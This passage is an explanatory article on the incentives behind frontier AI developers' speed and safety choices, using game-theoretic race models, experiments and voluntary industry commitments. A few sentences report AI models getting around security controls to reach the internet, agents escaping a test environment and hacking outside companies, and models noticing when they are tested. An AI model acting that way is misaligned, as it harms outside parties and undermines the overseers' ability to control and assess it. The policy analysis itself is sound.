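# How norms, legal restrictions, coordination and enforcement shape what AI developers do

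## What a developer weighs and where outside pressure enters

Frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most prominent in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, also grades Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek in its safety index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some laws define frontier developers by the computing power used in training. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a transparency law, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

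Governments, customers, employees and rivals all try to influence AI developers. How far they succeed depends on what a developer gains by moving quickly and what it stands to lose by ignoring them.

### Four decisions

Outside pressure mainly affects four decisions: how fast to train new models, how much to test them, when to release them and what to disclose.

Developers have most recently begun to restrain the speed of training. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei called the training delay a precaution and said no security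 incident had prompted it. OpenAI's delay in September followed an incident in which an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. Both companies concede that they lose ground by slowing down.

Testing takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could put into the next model. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Developers also decide how much outsiders may test. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some external testers said they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with capped use. These testers can advise developers but have little leverage over them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation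 organisation METR, pointed out that companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

The evidence from 2026 on whether developers delay releases is mixed. Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In late September OpenAI held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But that same month, soon after Amodei had publicly urged slower progress, Anthropic was considering a new release to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, three people told Reuters (*Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*, Mint). On September 22 the two companies launched models within hours of each other (*Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, The Straits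 Times). The companies presented these mostly as cheaper variants of models they already sold, so the launches do not flatly contradict the call for slower progress.

Disclosure covers what a developer tells the public, governments and other companies about a model's dangers and what has gone wrong. California requires a transparency report by the day of release and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of its discovery, though a developer may redact trade secrets. Disclosure also affects the other three decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists that announcement among the triggers of the summer's calls for a slowdown. Companies have a reason to disclose less because speaking openly about their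 failures gives critics their best evidence.

### Why ordinary incentives may not be enough

Most companies that sell dangerous products take some care over safety, because customers, courts and regulators penalize carelessness. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked whether the same forces would make AI companies careful enough. They compared AI with the drug industry, where reaching the market first is also valuable but companies do not compete by dropping safety work. They attributed this to liability, regulation and customers, which already make drug companies bear much of the cost of a failure, and argued that each of these forces is weaker in AI.

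Customers can reward a safer product only if they can recognise one. An airline passenger cannot inspect aviation software, and a complex neural network is no easier to judge from outside. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor method when an accident might be catastrophic or irreversible. The developer may not know the risk either. Anthropic has partly conceded this in its filing for a stock market listing, which describes models' awareness of being tested as a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess their safety, the Hindustan Times reported.

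Liability law should help with harm to people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. A court can make the manufacturer pay an injured pedestrian. But some harms from AI, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Others may be too large for a company to pay for. A company that can pay at most $50 billion loses the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in one a hundred times worse, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the worse one. The threat is still real for other harms, and Anthropic lists lawsuits over harm from its models among its business risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

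The same shortage of information limits ordinary regulation. A regulator who cannot measure a system's risk may set rules that are too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to another country, and the technology may change faster than the rules.

Competition makes all of this worse, provided that being first is worth a good deal. Askell and colleagues note that this condition may not hold, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, and they assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe it. Anthropic's filing suggests that the condition holds at least in part. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and it warned that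 its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The same article notes that no company has kept the market lead for long. Any single lead is therefore less valuable, but a developer also has to win it again with every model.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B are each about to build a model, and each can be careful or fast. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything the companies care about. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

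| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A gets 1 more by being fast in both cases, so A goes fast. B reasons in the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. Both going fast is the only equilibrium in this table, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described their own industry in much the same terms when they signed a petition acknowledging that no company could risk slowing down alone, and Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

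A penalty for going fast changes these payoffs. Each company weighs the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach. If the expected penalty is 1.5, a lone fast company gets 2.5 and two fast companies get 0.5 each. A then does better by being careful, whether B is careful (3 against 2.5) or fast (1 against 0.5). Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect, because going fast gained a company 1 before the penalty. A penalty of 10 with a 5% chance of punishment gives an expected penalty of only 0.5, which is too small to change A's choice, but a 20% chance raises it to 2, which is enough. If the threat works, neither company is penalized and both earn 3 instead of 2. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that binds it, as long as the rule also binds its rival.

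*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI development has this structure. It rejects the idea that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. It also warns readers to take only the order of such payoffs seriously, not the numbers.

Take the penalty away again, and suppose that a lone fast company gets 2.5 where it used to get 4. Perhaps a head start is worth less than people thought, or perhaps the rival will retaliate in the next round. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful (3 against 2.5). If B is fast, A still prefers to be fast (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both fast, and what each expects of the other decides between them. Let t be the probability that A gives to B being careful. Care is the better bet for A when

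3t + 1(1 − t) > 2.5t + 2(1 − t),

which works out to t > 2/3. Two companies that both prefer the careful outcome, and know it, will still both go fast if each is only 60% sure of the other. In the original table, by contrast, no amount of trust would have helped, because speed paid 1 more even against a rival who was certain to be careful.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues drew five factors from a general version of this table. They defined cooperation as companies keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else. The examples below come from OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

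- High trust: each company thinks it likelier that the other will be careful, so t rises. Companies can earn trust by showing what they spend on safety.
- Shared upside: the payoff when both are careful (the 3) goes up.
- Low exposure: a company loses less by being the only careful one (the 1 goes up). Electronics makers had to adopt lead-free solder in order to sell in the European Union, so a maker that complied had little to fear from one that did not.
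- Low advantage: a company gains less by being the only fast one (the 2.5 goes down). A manufacturer that departs from the USB standard gets a plug that fits almost nothing.
- Shared downside: the payoff when both are fast (the 2) goes down. After the Three Mile Island accident, which damaged the whole nuclear power industry, the industry set up and paid for its own inspectorate.

Shifting any one of the four payoffs by half a point lowers the trust that A needs from two-thirds to one-half. In the original table, speed is still the better choice in every case after the same shift. Small improvements therefore matter a lot when companies are already close to cooperating, but may have no visible effect when they are far from it.

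Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to what their rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised the chance of a setback at the end. In exploratory analyses across 338 participants, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The preregistered prediction failed, as raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose Unsafe. Volunteers in a short game may behave differently from a company's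 board, but this result is a reason not to assume that a heavier penalty will automatically make developers more careful.

### When a developer complies

The example reduces to a single condition. A developer complies with a rule or an expectation when

c ≤ pF + N.

Here c is the cost of complying, including ground lost to rivals. The chance of punishment is p, the penalty is F, and N is the loss of standing that a breach would bring with customers, staff, investors or officials. In the original table c is 1. With a penalty of 10, a 5% chance of punishment and a loss of standing worth 0.3, the right-hand side comes to 0.8, which is less than c, so the company breaks the rule. If the chance of punishment doubles, the right-hand side comes to 1.3 and the company complies. The condition simplifies by treating compliance as all or nothing and assuming that a company knows its own costs. Formal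 race models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also follow the companies' choices as the race unfolds.

Norms affect N. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, backed by approval and disapproval rather than law. It influences a developer to the extent that the developer needs the people who disapprove. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Amodei writes that those companies then nearly always took more interest in the practice. This is an executive's account of the company's own good influence, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers.

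Enforcement, which means detecting breaches and imposing consequences for them, affects p and F. California's law provides for civil penalties, which affect F. It also requires incidents to be reported, which affects p because regulators can't punish breaches they don't know about. The fines that regulators and courts actually collect may differ from the penalties the law allows.

Coordination acts on c. Rivals coordinate when they match their choices, either by agreement or because each expects the others to do the same. In the second version of the example, being careful lowers A's payoff by 1 if B is fast but raises it by half a point if B is careful. In February 2026, Anthropic made its own policy depend on its rivals in this way. It had promised in 2023 to halt work on a model that crossed certain risk thresholds. Under the revised policy, such pauses no longer apply if the company believes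 it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. If payoffs are like those in the original table, however, c is 1 whatever the rival does. Both companies would sign an agreement to be careful, but both would then break it unless a penalty, a loss of standing or the prospect of retaliation deterred them.

An option restriction is a rule that forbids a choice or requires permission for it, such as a ban on releasing a model or a licence requirement for training one. A ban formally removes the "fast" row from the table, but the company still has the model and can release it. The ban therefore relies on pF to deter the company, like any other rule, and if p is zero the table doesn't change. A ban that governments enforce against every competitor also lowers c, because a careful company no longer loses ground to a fast one.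 If the ban applies to A but not B, A has to be careful while B goes fast, and A's payoff is 1, the worst in the table.

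## When competing developers slow down without outside pressure

With no penalty and no loss of standing, the condition c ≤ pF + N becomes c ≤ 0, so a developer is careful only if care has no net cost. This can happen for two reasons. A company that causes a catastrophe loses its own future profits along with everyone else's, and a rival may respond to its restraint by slowing down too. Economists have tried to work out when these reasons are strong enough. Their results provide a baseline for judging outside intervention, because a law telling companies to slow down achieves little if they would have done so anyway, and otherwise needs real penalties.

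### The number of competitors and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) reduces the race to a single decision about safety. Each of n teams has a random skill at building AI, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

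Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose s = 1/5, which gives an 80% chance.

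If the teams all know each other's skill, these figures rise to 67% and 83%, because the leader can see when the runner-up is close and gives up safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between two ignorant teams removes the danger, but between two informed teams it still leaves a 42% chance of disaster. Both patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

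*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Firms in the model divide a limited budget between speed and safety, instead of having skill determined by luck. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it is achieved. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

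Executives can warn about the danger of AGI and invest billions in the race to build it without contradicting themselves. In an invented example, winning the race safely is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −20, and any AGI project has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But if a rival builds it, the expected value is −0.4 × 20 = −8. A firm that expects somebody to build AGI would therefore much rather do it first.

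### A race in which firms can react

Real companies watch each other for months and can change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, adds this possibility. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing, which means slowing capability development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

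Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

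A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They care only about profits and discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 per unit of time (the unit doesn't correspond to any calendar period). If both pace, moving at speed 1/2, their profits grow at 1/2 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and they run no risk. Each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at 1, but the risk of disaster acts like extra discounting, so each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

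The outcome depends on two cutoffs, both of which compare the danger avoided with the growth given up. A firm that paces slows by 1 − g. If its rival also paces, then for each unit of speed given up, the firm loses α from its own slower progress but avoids a loss of β from the rival's progress. Its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses the full (1 − g)α, here 1.

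| Disaster rate λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Racing is an equilibrium, lasting joint pacing is not |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing is an equilibrium, constant racing is not |

At a rate of 0.3, a firm that breaks away from pacing faces the same danger as in a joint race, because the leader alone determines the risk. It also earns at least as much as in a joint race, since its rival can't be ahead of it. It can therefore secure 0.435 whatever the rival does, and no promise or threat from the rival will make it settle for 0.4. (Fudenberg and Koh also prove that perpetual racing is sometimes the only possible outcome, but that needs heavier discounting than in this example.)

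This low-risk case is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more by racing than they would if both paced. It is also the most worrying case for everyone else. If the disaster rate stays at 0.3, disaster is certain eventually, and half of all such races would end within 2.3 time units. The firms give this little weight, because at a discount rate of 3 they value a dollar at that date at about a tenth of a cent. They also ignore harm to people outside the two firms, and would pace more readily if they counted it.

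At a rate of 0.9 both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the danger grows with distance from the threshold but has the same overall effect on the value of racing. If a firm with a small lead holds back until a rival that never slows has caught up, it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. It gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once.

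Pacing becomes worthwhile at a disaster rate of 1.2. While a leader is on the threshold and its rival is still behind, pacing lets the leader avoid the disaster rate of 1.2 and give up only 1 in growth. The leader will therefore hold back for a while, even against a rival that always races.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or developers are more patient. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so developers can no longer sustain constant racing at a disaster rate of 0.9. If g is 0.05, the lower cutoff is 0.95, so they cannot sustain pacing at that disaster rate.

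Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. Two firms that are already above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the paper's formulas make stopping worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 time units. Firms that would have to wait longer keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

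### How the threat of a race can prevent one

At a disaster rate of 0.9, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. If its rival notices at once, a firm that breaks away lowers the value of its future from 0.4 to 0.345. The threat is believable because a firm whose rival is racing does best by racing too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, for disaster rates up to the higher cutoff, a threat of this kind can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a joint race.

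The threat works less well if firms can hide what they are building. Suppose rivals see a new model only when it reaches the market, a time L after it was built. If one firm starts racing in secret, its first improvements go on sale after a time L. The rival then starts racing too, but its own improvements take another L to reach the market. During that second delay, the cheating firm sells improving models against a rival that still appears to be pacing, and it keeps the lead it builds up in that time.

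The value of cheating, counted from the day the first gains go on sale, is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term covers the period before the rival's answer. The firm's own progress adds 2 to its profit growth, the pacing rival takes away 0.5, and discounting and danger take away 3.9, which leaves a net rate of decline of 2.4. In the second term the rival is racing and takes away 1 instead of 0.5, so the rate becomes 2.9. Cheating stops paying when B(L) is no greater than the 0.4 from pacing, and the two are equal when

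1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L) = 0.4.

This gives e^(−2.4L) ≈ 0.232 and L ≈ 0.61, so firms can sustain pacing only if they detect rivals' progress within about 0.61 time units. By the end of a lag of that length, a cheating firm's profit is about 84% higher than if it had kept pacing. The longest workable lag depends heavily on the disaster rate. It is only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6, but at a rate of 1 or above firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

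Given these numbers, developers have a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect their work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company, who would report progress on models before their release. A developer that accepts one gives up the chance to cheat, so its rivals no longer have a reason to suspect it.

This is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team decides only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use what they learn to punish a breach, and the fear of punishment discourages breaches. An evaluator's report would probably reveal both how close a rival is and whether it has kept its commitments, so it could make the race safer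 or more dangerous. The benefit depends on the firms deciding beforehand how they will respond to a bad report.

Competing developers also have to believe that their rivals can stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and danger comes only from advancing the technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

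If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would not want to advance even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, never stopping becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in that equilibrium. Faster news rules it out, but also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

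Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. In the case where each firm would stop immediately if the other did, every equilibrium still ends in disaster if there is little trust. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Both may therefore wait, and early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

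### More than two developers

The models that allow firms to react include only two firms, but the frontier has more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models races between two to five labs. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

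Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay has to remove before a lab accepts it. An industry that acted as one would accept if the month lowered the total hazard by more than the discount rate r, here 0.25%. A lab in a race with N competitors (itself included) counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own research adds, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize. It accepts only if the month removes at least

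Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three labs this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure for the industry as a whole.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
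| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would devote half their computing power to research, so these figures are not forecasts. The model shows how much the prize must matter to labs if they race this hard, but not that they do. Without the prize, three labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If racing at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize would account for less of the gap between racing and a common rule.

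Whether adding labs makes each one race harder also depends on the assumptions. Gan assumes that, for a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rose in every case as the number of labs went from one to five.

The number of labs also affects whether one lab's restraint leads others to slow down. According to the University of Chicago article, if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, that depends on how large the prize is relative to what each lab is worth without it. For small changes from an even race, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that worth, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true, because the threshold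 is 0. The prize must be more than 3 times that worth with three labs, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. Below the threshold, rivals speed up. Gan's three-lab case is exactly at the threshold, so rivals ignore a small slowdown by one lab and only partly match a larger one. A two-firm model can easily overstate how much one lab's restraint slows the others.

The labs in Gan's model, however, choose a research share at the start and stick to it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of such punishment sustains pacing. Nobody has yet shown how well these threats work among four or five developers with different resources. With many firms, it is harder to tell who broke the pace first, and punishing one firm by racing also harms those that kept the pace.

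Another weakness of these models is that developers don't choose how much safety research to do, as real companies do. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold advances by itself, and Gan's labs spend a fixed 5% of their computing power on safety. When Gan raises that share to 25% for every lab, the labs respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, a smaller drop than if the labs had not sped up.

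Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms agree on the danger. Suppose company A puts the disaster rate at 0.9 and company B puts it at 0.3, with the other numbers as before. B will race whatever A does. Facing a rival that always races, A will race too, because 0.9 is below the higher cutoff of 1, so the less worried company determines what both do. AI executives and researchers disagree widely about the danger, so this disagreement may be a greater obstacle to voluntary pacing than hidden progress.

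### People and language models in the same race

These models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han tested that assumption by running a race between pairs of volunteers, recruited and paid through the website Prolific. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

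The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 units each. The table compares this with the expected payoff for two players who always choose Unsafe. It also shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on, next to the predictions of the researchers' evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) and are for the model's main reference setting.

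| Maximum setback risk | Expected units each if both always choose Unsafe | Predicted Unsafe choices | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

When the risk was highest, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always chose it could expect to lose almost everything. Unsafe was still very tempting, because a single Unsafe choice is enough to win a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice creates only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

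The gap between the 10% group and each of the others was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people had not behaved as their original model predicted. Their preregistered prediction about higher risk failed, and so did their second, that a participant's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would predict Unsafe play.

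The clearest result was that players appeared to imitate unsafe opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had registered a different type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. In an analysis of that type, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start.

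The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a fifth to a quarter. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The sample was also limited, as 340 of 471 recruits finished and 44% of those analysed came from South Africa. Most of the recruits who didn't finish ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

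Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17% of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, 83% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people. People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of any one model did. Sorting the games by their sequence of moves produced eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while the two Claude models almost always followed one of two, each of which began with both players choosing safety.

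In pilot races with three to five players, neither of the two small OpenAI models tested became steadily more reckless as the number of competitors increased. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%), but GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour barely changed with its position.

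The models may not have been following the game. In a comprehension test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing the prompt to describe the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results show how particular models respond to particular prompts, and they are poor evidence about how companies behave.

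Even the human results are only indirect evidence about voluntary pacing. The players were strangers who could not talk, make promises or bring in an inspector. A setback also harmed only the winner, who lost everything, so no player had the motive that sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the fear of a disaster that either side could cause and both would suffer.

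## Industry norms and voluntary commitments

Even without a regulator, a company can lose standing with people it depends on, which is the N in the condition c ≤ pF + N. Norms work through the threat of that loss, and so do voluntary commitments, which are written public promises that a company isn't legally required to make. The record since 2023 suggests that both can get developers to take steps that cost them little. They have done much less to get developers to take expensive steps, such as stopping work on a model.

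### Where a norm gets its force

Of the people a frontier developer depends on, researchers have the most direct influence over it, because rivals will readily hire those who leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic to air concerns about AI. According to the magazine Nautilus, Coxon's post on X set off a flurry of public warnings, and Amodei then published a first essay calling for slower development. This sequence doesn't prove that the resignation caused the essay, but it shows how quickly one employee's objection can become a public problem for a company.

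Journalists can damage a company's reputation by exposing its private practices. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites this case along with that of Apple, which apologised and made the practice opt-in after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. Both changes required little of the companies and did not affect how fast they could build products.

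Staff and investors don't always push towards caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. The board agreed to reinstate him within days. It had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of unsafe development, so staff and investors were not opposing safety by backing him. Still, they had enough power to overrule the body that was meant to restrain the chief executive.

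### The race to the top

Amodei believes that one company can use these pressures deliberately, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Its good practices attract talented people, which makes rivals want to match those practices, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. The main example is recruits who told rival companies why they had chosen Anthropic. Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

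Some safety practices have spread from one developer to others. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York later wrote the idea into law. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

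The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but doubts that the information it conveys is always accurate. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision, and a rival may then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting. Mowshowitz also reports that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the employee-like access they promised, partly because full access would expose intellectual property. Rivals copied the promise quickly, but all the companies, including the one that made it first, have found it harder to carry out.

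A more basic objection is that a safety-minded leader speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that being in front "also accelerates the field", though it gives a company more influence over the others. Amodei adds that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. If the standard at the "top" is still far too low, raising rivals to it does too little good to justify drawing them into a faster race.

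The disagreement is partly about whether a new lab can improve its rivals' conduct enough to offset the risk its entry adds. In Gan's illustrative model, going from two racing labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. A third lab that joined to improve the others' conduct would have to cut that 75% by more than a quarter to offset its own entry. It would need to do still more if rivals responded to better safety by speeding up, as labs in that model do. The required improvement would be smaller if another company would have taken the third lab's place anyway, as defenders of Anthropic's strategy usually assume. Nobody can observe the industry that would have existed without Anthropic, so the company's record can't settle the disagreement.

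### When publicity rewards care

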